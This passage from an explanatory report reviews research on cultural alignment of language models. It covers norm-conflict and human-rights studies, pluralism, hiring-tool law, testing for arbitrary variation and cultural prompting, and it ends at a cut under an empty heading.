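The woman may know the local custom and still not want to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on such conflicts. It takes customs from two existing collections and pairs each with a plausible personal preference against it, written by GPT-4o. For instance, guests at a dinner in India wait for the host, but one of them would like to start while the food is hot. The model being tested must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

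Mistral 7B almost always followed the local custom, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the person's preference most often. The country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, the person's age by 1% and their gender by 0.7%. Models allowed more preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and followed customs more in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. They also gave people less freedom in their own country than they gave visitors. If the same pattern holds for marriage, an Indian woman's wish to choose her own husband would count for less in India than an American visitor's.

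That is a fault if only the woman's values count, but it may be right under local values if people in India do give such wishes less weight. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of these situations and what would be socially appropriate. People's answers, like the models', depended more on the country where the situation took place than on the age or gender of the people in it.

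People agreed least when they judged situations in their own country. Those who know a custom best thus seem to be the most divided about it, perhaps because outsiders rely on a simpler picture. This is a problem for the local-values standard, under which the model should match insiders' values. However, Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, which tends to be higher in small groups. If opinion is evenly divided, average agreement will be 75% in groups of three and about 62% in groups of ten. The comparison is therefore reliable only if the groups were of similar size.

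The models did worse at recognising disagreement than at picking the majority's choice. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty about a situation and how divided people were about it was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling the models to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender didn't reliably help. With that instruction, DeepSeek's error in predicting how many people would allow the preference rose from 0.092 to 0.128, while Qwen's fell from 0.188 to 0.146.

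Most of these models are small, and they could choose only between two actions, whereas a good adviser might suggest a compromise. A larger model might also be better at recognizing which customs are contested. A model that adapts to local values but can't recognize this may confidently tell the woman what "people in your culture" do when half of them do something else.

### Whether the rights floor stays in place

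A minimum standard of human rights protects a user only if the model still applies it when the language or the system prompt changes. Samway and colleagues gave eleven models 144 scenarios in eight languages, each about a government that restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Scores run from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the widest range, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Most also accepted severe restrictions more readily in a declared emergency, especially after a natural disaster.

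The persona had an even larger effect. One system prompt described the model as "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", and another as a defender of government authority and social control. In English, the average scores under these two prompts differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 with no persona and nearly 5 as the defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 with the same authoritarian persona, so a model can keep to a minimum standard even when given such a persona.

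Not every endorsement breaches the floor. Human rights law permits some restrictions, for instance on entering a disaster area, and a score of 4 means the model accepted the measure under certain conditions. A model that argues for one side on request is also doing what the developer asked. The differences between languages are harder to excuse because the scenarios were the same, but translation may have contributed to them. Samway and colleagues used Google Translate for the scenarios and translated the replies back into English before they were rated.

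Four people also rated 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from these people when giving numbers, but nine did when answering in their own words, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. The sample is too small to show how people in general would judge the scenarios, but a model's rating from 1 to 5 may not reflect how it would talk about rights in conversation.

All the scenarios concern governments, and a model whose answers oppose an authoritarian state may still be lenient towards a strict father. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the woman's message saying that her father will throw her out if she refuses, sending it in Hindi and in English, and checking whether the model's replies treat the threat as coercion in both languages.

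### Forms of pluralism

AI researchers usually discuss these questions as *pluralism*, the idea that a model should serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question, and is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from whatever viewpoint the prompt specifies. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

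| Form | Reply to the marriage question | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable view of the match | Same answer for everyone |
| Steerable | Advises from a specified viewpoint, such as her country's or her own | Local values, or her own |
| Distributional | Recommends accepting as often as people in her country would | Local values |

The Overton form is attractive because women in India and Sweden could receive the same reply without either having to accept the other's values. But Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, so the reasonable answers may differ between the two countries. They also warn of false balance, where a model gives a weak view the same standing as a strong one. Either woman may also find the reply unhelpful, because she asked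 what to do and got a list of opinions.

Cultural prompting is a kind of steering, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce the people they describe to stereotypes. The findings of Wightman and colleagues suggest that "Swedish" and "Bulgarian" are such labels.

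Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues propose for it, but it produces strange advice. If 60% of people in her country would accept the match, the model would randomly tell 60 of every 100 women in her position to accept and the other 40 to refuse.

A rights floor can limit any of the three forms. Sorensen and colleagues allow for restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and say that developers may want to rule out some viewpoints, such as hate speech. None of the three forms corresponds to the fair-procedure standard, because they describe what a model should produce without specifying who chooses the reasonable answers, the viewpoints or the population.

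Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that any claim of pluralism must at least state whose preferences it refers to. Their invented example shows why. Suppose that a country consists of two equally large groups, and that 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. The country as a whole is split evenly:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

A model that swaps the two groups' answers also gets 50%, which matches the country's overall figure perfectly, but it is wrong about both groups. If the groups were parents and daughters and the option were accepting a marriage match, the model would attribute each generation's opinion to the other.

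Wu and Bodhwani also reviewed 70 studies and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a human group for comparison. Most of the 29 steered models towards a viewpoint or matched them to the distribution of people's answers, and none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or smaller group. So the researchers found no test of whether a model can describe the disagreement within India about arranged marriage. Such a description might help the woman more than the average Indian opinion would.

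They treat personalisation as a separate goal, because a model can predict one user's preferences perfectly and still misrepresent everybody else's. That user may accept this when she is using the model for her own decision.

### What the law requires of hiring tools

For automated hiring, legislators have chosen some standards. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, these include software that ranks CVs or scores applicants' written answers, even if recruiters can override the ranking. Software that helps applicants tailor their CVs does not count as a recruitment tool. The high-risk rules would therefore probably cover a program that rewards individualist phrases, but not one that suggests them to applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists as high-risk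 certain systems that control access to essential public services, which could include the care agency's software.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Tools already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

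Once the duties apply, providers must have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation lets providers and the employers who use their tools process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for these biases, but only under strict safeguards and when there is no other way. Without such data, an employer would struggle to find out whether collectivist letters come mostly from one ethnic group.

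In the United States, the main federal rule is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to employers whether people or programs screen job applicants. If a hiring practice disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under the statute. New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023.

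These discrimination rules protect people as members of groups, and a collectivist way of writing is not itself a protected characteristic. In the invented hiring example, the gap in pass rates would matter legally if the two groups differed in, for instance, national origin. But a preference that hurt both groups equally would probably not count as discrimination.

### Can any standard justify incidental variation?

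An arbitrary change that affects all groups alike may also be legal without being fair. Suppose the model advises the woman to accept the match when "accept" is the first option in the prompt and to decline when "accept" is the second. This violates the standard that everyone should get the same answer. Neither her country's values nor her own depend on the order of the options, so at most one of the two replies can fit either set of values, unless those values leave the question open. If she is undecided, both replies fit her own values equally well.

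The other two standards are more permissive. Both replies may respect her right to refuse, and in that case the rights floor permits the variation. A panel of affected people might also decide that removing the last bit of variation is not worth what it would require. Three of the five standards therefore usually rule out incidental variation, while the other two can allow it but give no reason to want it.

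Lotteries offer a better argument for accepting incidental variation. If two applicants are equally good and there is only one interview slot, drawing lots is fair because each has the same chance. Trhlik and colleagues found that a change of task mostly reorders outcomes that are close together, so incidental variation might work like a lottery between applicants who are nearly equal. But the lottery is fair only if the order of the applicants is random. If the software lists applicants alphabetically and the model slightly favours the first, it will choose Adams over an equally good Zhou every time.

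Some variation between employers could also be useful. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If every company used the same model with the same settings, an applicant it rated poorly might be rejected everywhere, while different settings would give her another chance. But employers could also give her that chance by using different criteria that they can explain, and then she would at least know why one company liked her letter and another did not.

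People can also mistake a relevant difference for an incidental one, as with the roles of hiring manager and applicant. Anyone who calls a change incidental has to explain why it shouldn't matter, which is much easier for the order of a list than for a role.

The two remaining defences are that the variation is a deliberate lottery or that it is a remnant someone has chosen to tolerate. Both require someone to know about the variation and decide to allow it. If the father gets fewer hours of care because an engineer reversed the order of the ratings, an agency that never compared the two versions can't use either defence.

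## Testing for arbitrary variation before deployment

A test for arbitrary variation must allow cultural adaptation, because a model whose answers never varied could not respond to a family's circumstances.

*Repertoires, Not Scores*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that unstable answers may be a sign of cultural competence. Researchers usually score a model by how closely it matches a country's average answers to Hofstede's questions or the World Values Survey. This assumes that people have stable values and express them everywhere. Many sociologists now think of culture as a *repertoire*, a stock of habits and justifications from which people pick what suits the occasion. A woman may defer to her father at home and argue with her manager at work, and both are part of her culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes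 20 benchmarks, many of which treat culture as a set of fixed facts or uniform values.

The argument can justify cultural adaptation but not incidental variation. Existing benchmarks cannot distinguish between the two, so *Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes two measures that might do so.

### Useful shifts divided by arbitrary ones

The first measure is *persistence*:

persistence = shift across substantive contexts / shift across incidental changes

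Suppose the care agency's software rates the daughter's duty from 1 to 5, and each change in the rating is divided by 4 to give a shift between 0 and 1. Adding to the file that a brother lives next door and has offered to help lowers the rating by 0.8 points, a shift of 0.20. Rewording the instructions changes it by 0.2 points, a shift of 0.05. Persistence is then 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, so the information about the brother affects the rating four times as much as the rewording. If rewording changed the rating by a whole point, persistence would be 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the rewording would affect the rating more than the information about the brother.

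A model can have a high ratio and still give bad advice. The ratio ignores direction, so it would be the same if the rating had risen when the brother offered to help. A model that applies a crude stereotype to every Indian family, however the prompt is worded, also gets a high ratio. A model that barely reacts to anything can get one too, since 0.04 / 0.01 is also 4. Developers should therefore publish both shifts along with the ratio.

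The result also depends on which changes someone counts as substantive. In a hypothetical test, a new role shifts the ratings by 0.30, the brother by 0.10 and the wording by 0.05. If the role counts as substantive, the average substantive shift is 0.20 and persistence is 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. If it counts as incidental, as Khan and colleagues assumed in their hiring study, persistence is 0.10 / 0.175, or about 0.57. Both results come from the same data, so the ratio can't settle the dispute over whether roles are substantive.

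Random noise also affects the measurement. If a model's answer to a question is yes half the time under both of two wordings, the share of yes answers in 50 runs of each will still differ by about 0.08 on average. A perfectly stable model with a real adaptation of 0.20 would then appear to have a persistence of only 2.5 (0.20 / 0.08). Comparing two sets of runs of the same prompt shows how much of the measured shift is noise.

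### Comparing the model's range with people's

The second measure, *repertoire alignment*, compares how often a model gives each answer with how often people do, separately for every combination of question and context. *Repertoires, Not Scores* illustrates its measures with indirect requests, such as saying "it's warm in here" to get someone to open a window. One simple way to calculate the difference between the two distributions is

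divergence = ½ × sum of |people's share − model's share| over all answers

Suppose 80% of people would ask a friend for a favour directly, but only 20% would ask a boss that way. A model that asks directly half the time in both settings matches the overall average of 50%, but its divergence is 0.30 in each setting because it doesn't adjust to who is being asked.

Other work suggests that models often have too narrow a range. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* found that models' stories and ideas were plausible but stayed near the centre of what people produce. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) examined World Values Survey answers from ten countries and found that some models erred by producing no coherent consensus for a country, and others by producing far more agreement than its people show.

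The human data for this measure are expensive to collect because a survey average is no use for a specific context. To get suitable data for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), researchers recruited at least 150 people per community and asked them about realistic situations as well as general values. With 150 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the margin is larger for subgroups. The effort seems worthwhile, since the study found that models told to answer for a culture still understate its diversity and reflect some subgroups more than others.

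Even an excellent match only shows that the model reflects what people do. If case workers in some district expect more from daughters than from sons, a model with perfect repertoire alignment will reproduce that difference.

### Why a values questionnaire is a poor substitute

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) show one reason not to replace these tests with a standard questionnaire. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had also answered. Some of its statements point in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should mostly disagree with "I keep my cool". People answered this way, but models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to the opposite kind too.

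Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from this *response bias* with two formulas:

trait = midpoint + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − midpoint

F is the average answer to statements that describe the trait, and R is the average answer to statements that describe its opposite. A model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. It would look anxious on a questionnaire with only statements about being worried, and relaxed on one with only statements about being calm.

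If ρ is the correlation between F and R across respondents, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the systematic variation between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was +0.68 among the models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounted for 84% of the systematic variation among models and 9% among people. Across all five traits, the share was 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average as the open models, but still more than the average person.

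These percentages measure differences between models, so a leaning that all 56 models shared would not affect them. The result is therefore a stronger objection to ranking models than to saying that models in general lean one way. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, and nobody knows the figure for cultural values. Hofstede's individualism formula cancels a uniform preference for high numbers by subtracting answers from one another, but a single question about the importance of God cannot do this. The care agency could adapt Hofstede's approach by also asking how acceptable it would be for the daughter to leave the care to professionals. If the model answers 4 both to that question and to the one about her duty, it may simply favour 4.

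Another reason is that the questionnaire may predict what a model writes no better than it predicted models' choices in *Knowing But Not Doing*. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of open models on a questionnaire of 40 Schwartz portraits and on 5,144 situations. In each situation, the models rated ready-made responses, chose between pairs of them and wrote their own. Across the 14 models with usable data, the typical correlation between the rankings of the ten values in the questionnaire and in the free answers was 0.037, practically zero.

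That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the portraits and the situations were about different things. When Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings with free answers to the same situations, the typical correlation was 0.43, and between ratings and choices it was 0.73. Part of the remaining gap comes from the software that identified values in the text. One program found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every one.

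In one example, a person is facing divorce. The model GLM-4.7 rated a response about personal growth and a support network highest. When it had to choose between responses, it picked a different response in all eight comparisons, and when it answered in its own words, it suggested a divorce lawyer. The care agency therefore needs ratings from the actual software.

### A test for the care agency's software

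A company that sells this software to care agencies in Britain and India should start its tests from realistic case files, ideally old cases with the personal details changed. Didenko and colleagues point out that obvious cues in the wording may let a model detect which value a researcher is testing and give the socially desirable answer. A file written like a routine office form has fewer such cues than one that explicitly describes a conflict between duty and independence.

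Each file needs a second version in which one relevant fact is different, such as whether the father can wash himself. *PragAlign* (2026), which helps people write suitable replies in Chinese and Japanese, lists facts worth varying, including the relationship between the people involved, who else will read the message, who is responsible and how urgent the matter is. It does not infer the right reply from a cultural label alone, which is also a sound rule for writing test cases.

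The company should then test with the exact system prompt, response scale and model version that its customers will get. Even then, the model may answer the same request differently. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent the same 100 requests to a model twice, a day apart, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions. It repeated the full ranking in 78 cases. The model had not changed overnight, since repeats on a single day agreed about as often. They suspect the cause is the way shared servers process many customers' requests together. Many of their candidates were nearly tied, so a rating from 1 to 5 will probably be steadier, but the company should measure how much ratings vary across identical requests before attributing a shift to wording.

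Testers must balance the order of the ratings, listing them from weak duty to strong in half the runs and from strong to weak in the other half. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, position affected the choices of all 18 models that had enough valid data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, so no single correction would work for every model. Reversing the order is also a slightly better use of money than repeating a prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5% of the time when researchers averaged over different orders, compared with 60.9% when they spent the same amount on repeats.

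To test rewordings, the company needs versions of the prompt that its engineers could just as well have written. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) recommends checking whether the conclusions hold across such defensible variants, since individual answers will nearly always change a little.

### How many runs it takes

Changing one setting at a time would miss some effects. For example, the reasoning mode might make no difference in English but raise every rating in Hindi. A *factorial* test detects such effects by trying every combination of settings.

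| What changes | Versions | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Case assessor, family adviser | 2 |
| Reasoning mode | On, off | 4 |
| Language | English, Hindi | 8 |
| Stated country | Britain, India | 16 |
| Relevant fact | Father can or can't wash himself | 32 |
| Order of ratings | Weak to strong, strong to weak | 64 |
| Wording | Three versions | 192 |

With 50 case files, the test takes 192 × 50 = 9,600 runs. Repeating a tenth of them to measure the noise brings the total to 10,560. Testing every combination of language and country shows whether the model treats a Hindi speaker in Birmingham the same way as one in Delhi. Adding a third country and its language would raise the main test to 21,600 runs.

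Every run is used in every comparison. To test the order of the ratings, for example, the company compares 4,800 runs with 4,800 others. But all 9,600 runs come from the same 50 families, so they are not independent observations. In Didenko and colleagues' test, treating every repeated run as independent would have made the margins of error about 5.5 times too small.

The safe method is to calculate one difference per case file, such as its average rating in one order minus its average in the other, and then analyse the 50 differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, their average has a standard error of 0.6 / √50 = 0.085. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 2.8 × 0.085 = 0.24 points. Detecting a shift half that size with the same probability requires about four times as many case files. The company can do this without extra runs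 by testing each of 200 files in 48 combinations, a balanced quarter of the total, because 200 × 48 is also 9,600.

Opposite shifts cancel out in an average, so the company should report shifts separately for daughters and sons, for the two countries and languages, and for any other group with enough cases. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that country and language labels hide large differences, and recommends that testers state which dialects and minority groups their material includes. The company should also count how many families cross the threshold for getting help, since what matters to the father is whether his family gets it.

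### Who judges the answers

Test runs can show that the ratings for Britain and India differ, but people have to judge whether the difference makes sense. Care workers and families in each country are the obvious candidates. They should read the file and the rating without knowing which settings produced it. They need a random sample as well as the cases in which the rating changed, because otherwise they would miss ratings that are consistently wrong.

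Developers often neglect to test for arbitrary variation before deployment. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed safety datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found that most do not report where their raters come from. Using a model as the judge is cheaper but risky. Every eligible model in Chetvergov and colleagues' study preferred its own earlier answer to the alternatives, so a model that grades its own advice will probably rate it too highly.

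Reviewers can also mistake good grammar for cultural knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human evaluators scored the Igbo written by four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, as nearly faultless, but the models had poor knowledge of Igbo culture. An English-speaking manager who asks only whether the Hindi version reads well could miss a similar problem.

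### Setting the rules first, then trying to break the software

The company wants to sell its software, so it has a reason to interpret unclear results in its favor. It can limit this risk through *preregistration*, which means writing down before the test which changes count as incidental, how it will measure their effects and what result would stop the launch.

The result of Zhu and Zhang's experiment depended heavily on the choice of measure. They had decided in advance that at least 99% of the full rankings must be identical, so 78% was a clear failure. In the same data, the top candidate stayed the same in 95% of cases, and the order of any two candidates in 98.6%. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called the model almost perfectly stable. But the 99% threshold was unwise, because no model on those servers could have met it. Zhu and Zhang estimate that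 a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have revealed this. The care company should run a small pilot, set its limits and only then begin.

Preregistration also protects against false alarms. Testing seven changes in ten groups produces 70 comparisons, of which three or four would look significant by chance. If the company names its few most important comparisons beforehand, it can treat the others as leads to follow up.

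A planned test covers only the variations its designers thought of. In an adversarial check, testers try to make the software fail. They might move the daughter's job offer to the end of the file, give the family a name associated with a particular caste, or paste in a letter from an uncle who insists that daughters always stay. If one of these changes alters the father's hours, the company has found a fault that an average over 9,600 runs could have hidden. The company can't use these cases to estimate how often such faults occur, because the testers picked them for being difficult.

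The company should repeat the full test whenever it changes the prompt or the model. Running a smaller fixed set of cases every week can reveal unannounced changes by the model's provider.

### Faults that would survive the test

Most of these checks would miss a consistent bias. If the software's answers reflect excessive expectations of daughters in every role, language and wording, its persistence may still be very high. The company would notice the bias only if it also swapped the daughter for a son or if the reviewers objected, and reviewers who share those expectations may not object.

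The test can also miss rare faults. If changing the order of the ratings moves none of 50 randomly chosen families across the threshold for getting help, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, or 600 families at an agency that serves 10,000. Because the test checks only the software's output, it can't show whether case workers follow a rating of 4 without question, or whether families begin to describe themselves differently once they learn which descriptions make help more likely.

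## Changing the prompt: country instructions, optimised prompts and user choice

A company that finds an unwanted cultural leaning when testing a model can try to correct it in the system prompt. Rewriting a prompt takes little work, requires no access to the model's parameters and is easy to undo. The obvious method to try first is cultural prompting, which adds only one sentence to the prompt.

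### From one sentence to an anthropologist's checklist

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, proposed cultural prompting as a remedy for the Western default they had found in five GPT models. They first told each model to answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map as "an average human being". Then they repeated the questions for 107 countries and territories, telling the model each time that it was an average human being born and living there. For all but the oldest model, they averaged the answers over ten versions of the instruction, which replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person". They placed the answers on the map and measured their distance from each country's real position.

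Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of the countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers already matched Finland's almost exactly, so nearly any change would have made the match worse, but the resulting error is large. When the model answered as a Finn, its answers were about as far from those of real Finns as its default answers were from those of countries on average. A company that adds the user's country to every prompt may therefore help users in Jordan but harm users in Finland.

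In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) tried a longer instruction, which they called anthropological prompting. It lists seven things to consider, including insiders' and outsiders' views of a question, family networks, income, personal experience and the principle that no culture is better than another. It then describes a person by age, sex, region, education, class and marital status, and requires a paragraph of reasoning before the answer.

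With GPT-3.5, the share of answers that exactly matched those of real Egyptian respondents rose from 24.4% to 28.4%, and the match became more even across social classes and levels of education. But the ordinary prompt did not ask for reasoning, so the gain may have come from the reasoning rather than the anthropology. The comparison also covers only one country and one model, which is now very old.

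### Eight models and six countries

Luther and Brown ran a broader test in 2025 with Hofstede's questionnaire. Their system prompt told each of eight models that it was "an average person" answering a survey, either with no country or from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Each model completed the 24 questions 50 times with each of the seven prompts, at the highest randomness setting. That makes 67,200 answers in total. Luther and Brown then calculated

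distance = sum of |model's score − country's score| over the six Hofstede dimensions

and counted a distance below 90, or 15 points per dimension, as a strong match. The table adds up each model's distances to the six countries. The last column shows for how many of the six the instruction improved the match.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Change | Closer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
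| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −24.5% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −23.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14.3% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −13.6% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11.3% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −5.9% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −3.6% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | +37.6% | 1 |

(Luther and Brown's own percentages differ because they divide by the total with the country named.)

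Seven of the eight models moved closer overall, but the instruction made the match worse in 17 of the 48 combinations of model and country. The instructions for France and Iran each failed with five models.

The instruction for Japan reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's distance to Japan from 251.87 to 97.95, while GPT-5's distance hardly changed, from 255.07 to 252.55. GPT-5's answers still changed a great deal, which a developer would miss by looking only at the total distance. Its uncertainty avoidance score rose from 30 to 81, close to Japan's 92. But its individualism score fell from 78 to −4, far below Japan's 46, and its masculinity score fell from 68 to 22, although Japan's is 95. These errors cancelled out the improvement in uncertainty avoidance.

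The instruction for France increased DeepSeek-V3.1's distance to France from 153.11 to 208.71. For example, it lowered the model's power distance score from 40 to 25, although France's score is 68. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

When GPT-5 answered as an Iranian, its answers were 202.7 points from Iran's scores and 83.97 from China's. They were closer to China's scores than its answers as a Chinese person, which were 181.37 points away. The largest error was in long-term orientation, where GPT-5 scored 76.5 as an Iranian, while Iran's score is about 14 and China's about 87.

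GPT-5 seems to have one profile for Asia and another for the West. Its individualism score was between −4 and 13 for the four Asian countries, but 88 for the United States and 92 for France. Its power distance score was between 84 and 101 for the Asian countries, but 10 for the United States and 57 for France. A user from Tehran who names her country may therefore get answers based on a general idea of Asian culture.

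How exaggerated this contrast is depends on which human data it is compared with. Luther and Brown's distances match an older set of Hofstede scores, in which the United States scores 91 for individualism and China 20, a gap of 71 points. GPT-5's American and Chinese scores are 89 points apart, not much more than that. But in the set that *CDEval* used, the gap between the two countries is only 17 points.

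The result for Llama 3.1 depends on very few answers. With every prompt, its individualism score was either 41.95 or 6.95. A one-step change on a single question produces that 35-point difference. Llama apparently gave the same answers in almost every run, so its 50 surveys contain little more information than one survey would.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study, tested whether the instruction works better in the country's own language. When the prompt named no country, six models were a total of 1,350 points from China in English and 1,145 in Chinese. With an instruction to answer as a Chinese person, the total fell to 948 in English and 1,059 in Chinese. A developer who wants a model to answer for China may therefore do better with an English instruction, at least on this survey.

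### Letting a program write the instruction

Software could search for a better wording of the instruction. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DSPy, the optimisation program that Khan and colleagues had used. A second model, the proposer, writes several versions of the cultural instruction. The model under test uses each version to answer the ten map questions for a set of training countries. DSPy calculates the average distance between its answers and the countries' real positions, keeps the best versions and has the proposer write more.

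The researchers compared two search methods. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the best instruction so far. MIPROv2 searches more widely and can also add worked examples to the prompt. It uses earlier results to decide which combinations to try next. In each of five rounds, the researchers optimised the prompt on 80% of the countries and tested it on the rest.

The table gives the average distance on the map for five open-weight models. The handwritten instruction was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The large model GPT-OSS 120B was the proposer in both optimised columns.

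| Model | No country | Handwritten | COPRO | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.021 | 1.350 |
| Llama 4 | 2.819 | 2.006 | 1.163 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 2.250 | 1.499 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.695 | 1.369 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.860 | 1.364 |

MIPROv2 with the large proposer gave the best result for four of the five models, and for Llama 4 it cut the remaining distance by more than half. For Llama 3.3, the handwritten sentence beat every optimised prompt. Eren and colleagues also tried a very small proposer, Llama 3.2 1B, which usually did worse. Across both methods and both proposers, only 8 of the 20 optimised prompts beat the handwritten one. A company that optimises prompts this way needs a capable proposer and should keep the handwritten sentence for comparison.

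The test used countries that were new to the optimiser, but the same ten questions it had trained on. The results therefore show that an optimised prompt can work for another country, but not that it improves answers to other questions. In the test by Khan and colleagues, the optimised prompt still produced poor imitations of countries. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map does not guarantee suitable behaviour in conversations or decisions.

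### Describing values instead of nationality

All these instructions name a country and leave the model to infer what its people value. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes the values directly. A language model turns each of one person's answers to the ten map questions into a sentence about what that person values. Another model receives these sentences and answers new survey questions as that person. To simulate Ghana, the researchers repeat this for a sample of Ghanaian respondents and average the results.

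They tested twelve models on 35 other World Values Survey questions in ten countries and territories. For most combinations of model and place, the value personas predicted the average human answer better than either the country's name or personas based on characteristics such as age and education. The gains were largest for places that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value personas improved predictions only modestly, so the values already supplied much of the information that the country would otherwise have provided.

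This comparison favours the value personas, because they contain real answers from people in the country and the country prompt contains none. Some of the new questions are also similar to the old ones. For instance, someone's answer about the importance of God strongly predicts their answer about the importance of religion. The study is still good evidence that a few facts about what a person values can be more useful to a model than their nationality.

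Even with these personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) measured a similar problem in six small models that imitated people from 14 countries. Each persona specified country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. On a scale from 0 to 100, real people from different countries differed by 37.9 points on average, while the personas differed by only 17.5 to 31.2, depending on the model.

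Abels and colleagues correct for this after the model has answered. They start from the probability pₖ that the model gives to each rating rₖ and calculate new probabilities:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution, making rare answers more common. Flattening can also shift the average, so β is chosen to restore it. Suppose a model gives ratings from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1%, 1%, 16%, 81% and 1%, for an average of 3.8. Flattening with T = 2 changes these to about 6%, 6%, 25%, 56% and 6%, but lowers the average to 3.5. The second factor then changes them to about 2%, 3%, 19%, 65% and 11%, which brings the average back to 3.8 with more variety than in the original distribution.

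The researchers set T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it would not help the woman with the job offer, because she gets one reply and making it more random would not make it fit her better. Abels and colleagues also warn that accurate averages don't imply accurate predictions about individuals, which an advice app would need.

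### Four designs for an advice app

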